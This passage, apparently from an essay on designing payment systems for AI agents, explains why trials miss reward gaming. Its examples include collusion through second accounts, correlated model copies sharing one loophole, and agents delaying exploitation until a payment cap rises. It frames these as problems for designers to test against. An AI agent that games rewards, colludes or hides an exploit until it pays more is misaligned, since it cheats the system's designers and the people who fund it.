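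Testing for new arrivals is even harder. If the town that paid for dead pests had first tried its bounty on only the five catchers, the results would have looked good and given no sign that a breeder might arrive. Similarly, a trial of the VCG auction with three independent bidders would confirm that honest bidding is best, because manipulating the auction requires an agreement between bidders or a second account.

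Adding more agents of the same kind does little to solve this. If 1,000 independent test agents all behave well, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such agents would game the reward. Among 100,000 agents in use, up to 300 could still do so. And 1,000 copies of one model are not independent, since they are likely to miss the same loophole. Karten's 100 workers had different jobs and opinions but ran on the same model, so they varied less than one would expect from their biographies. The 0.3% figure also no longer applies once a new model enters.

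A more useful trial would add an agent that only tries to collect as much reward as possible, and give it abilities that real newcomers might have, such as extra accounts, private messages or a way to produce claims with very little effort. The designer would then compare its earnings with those of agents that do the work. If the newcomer earns more, others have a reason to adopt its method, even if the population looks healthy now. In the town's trial, an agent allowed to breed pests would have exposed the flaw at once. But someone has to think of breeding first, or build a simulation rich enough for the agent to discover it. The designer also has to repeat the trial whenever a much more capable model appears.

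Launching with a low cap on total payments can serve as a further test, with real agents and limited losses. But an agent that finds a loophole early may gain more by waiting to exploit it until the cap rises. Competition discourages waiting, because a rival may exploit the loophole first and take the money. This risk is much smaller if one owner controls most of the agents, since they can all wait together.
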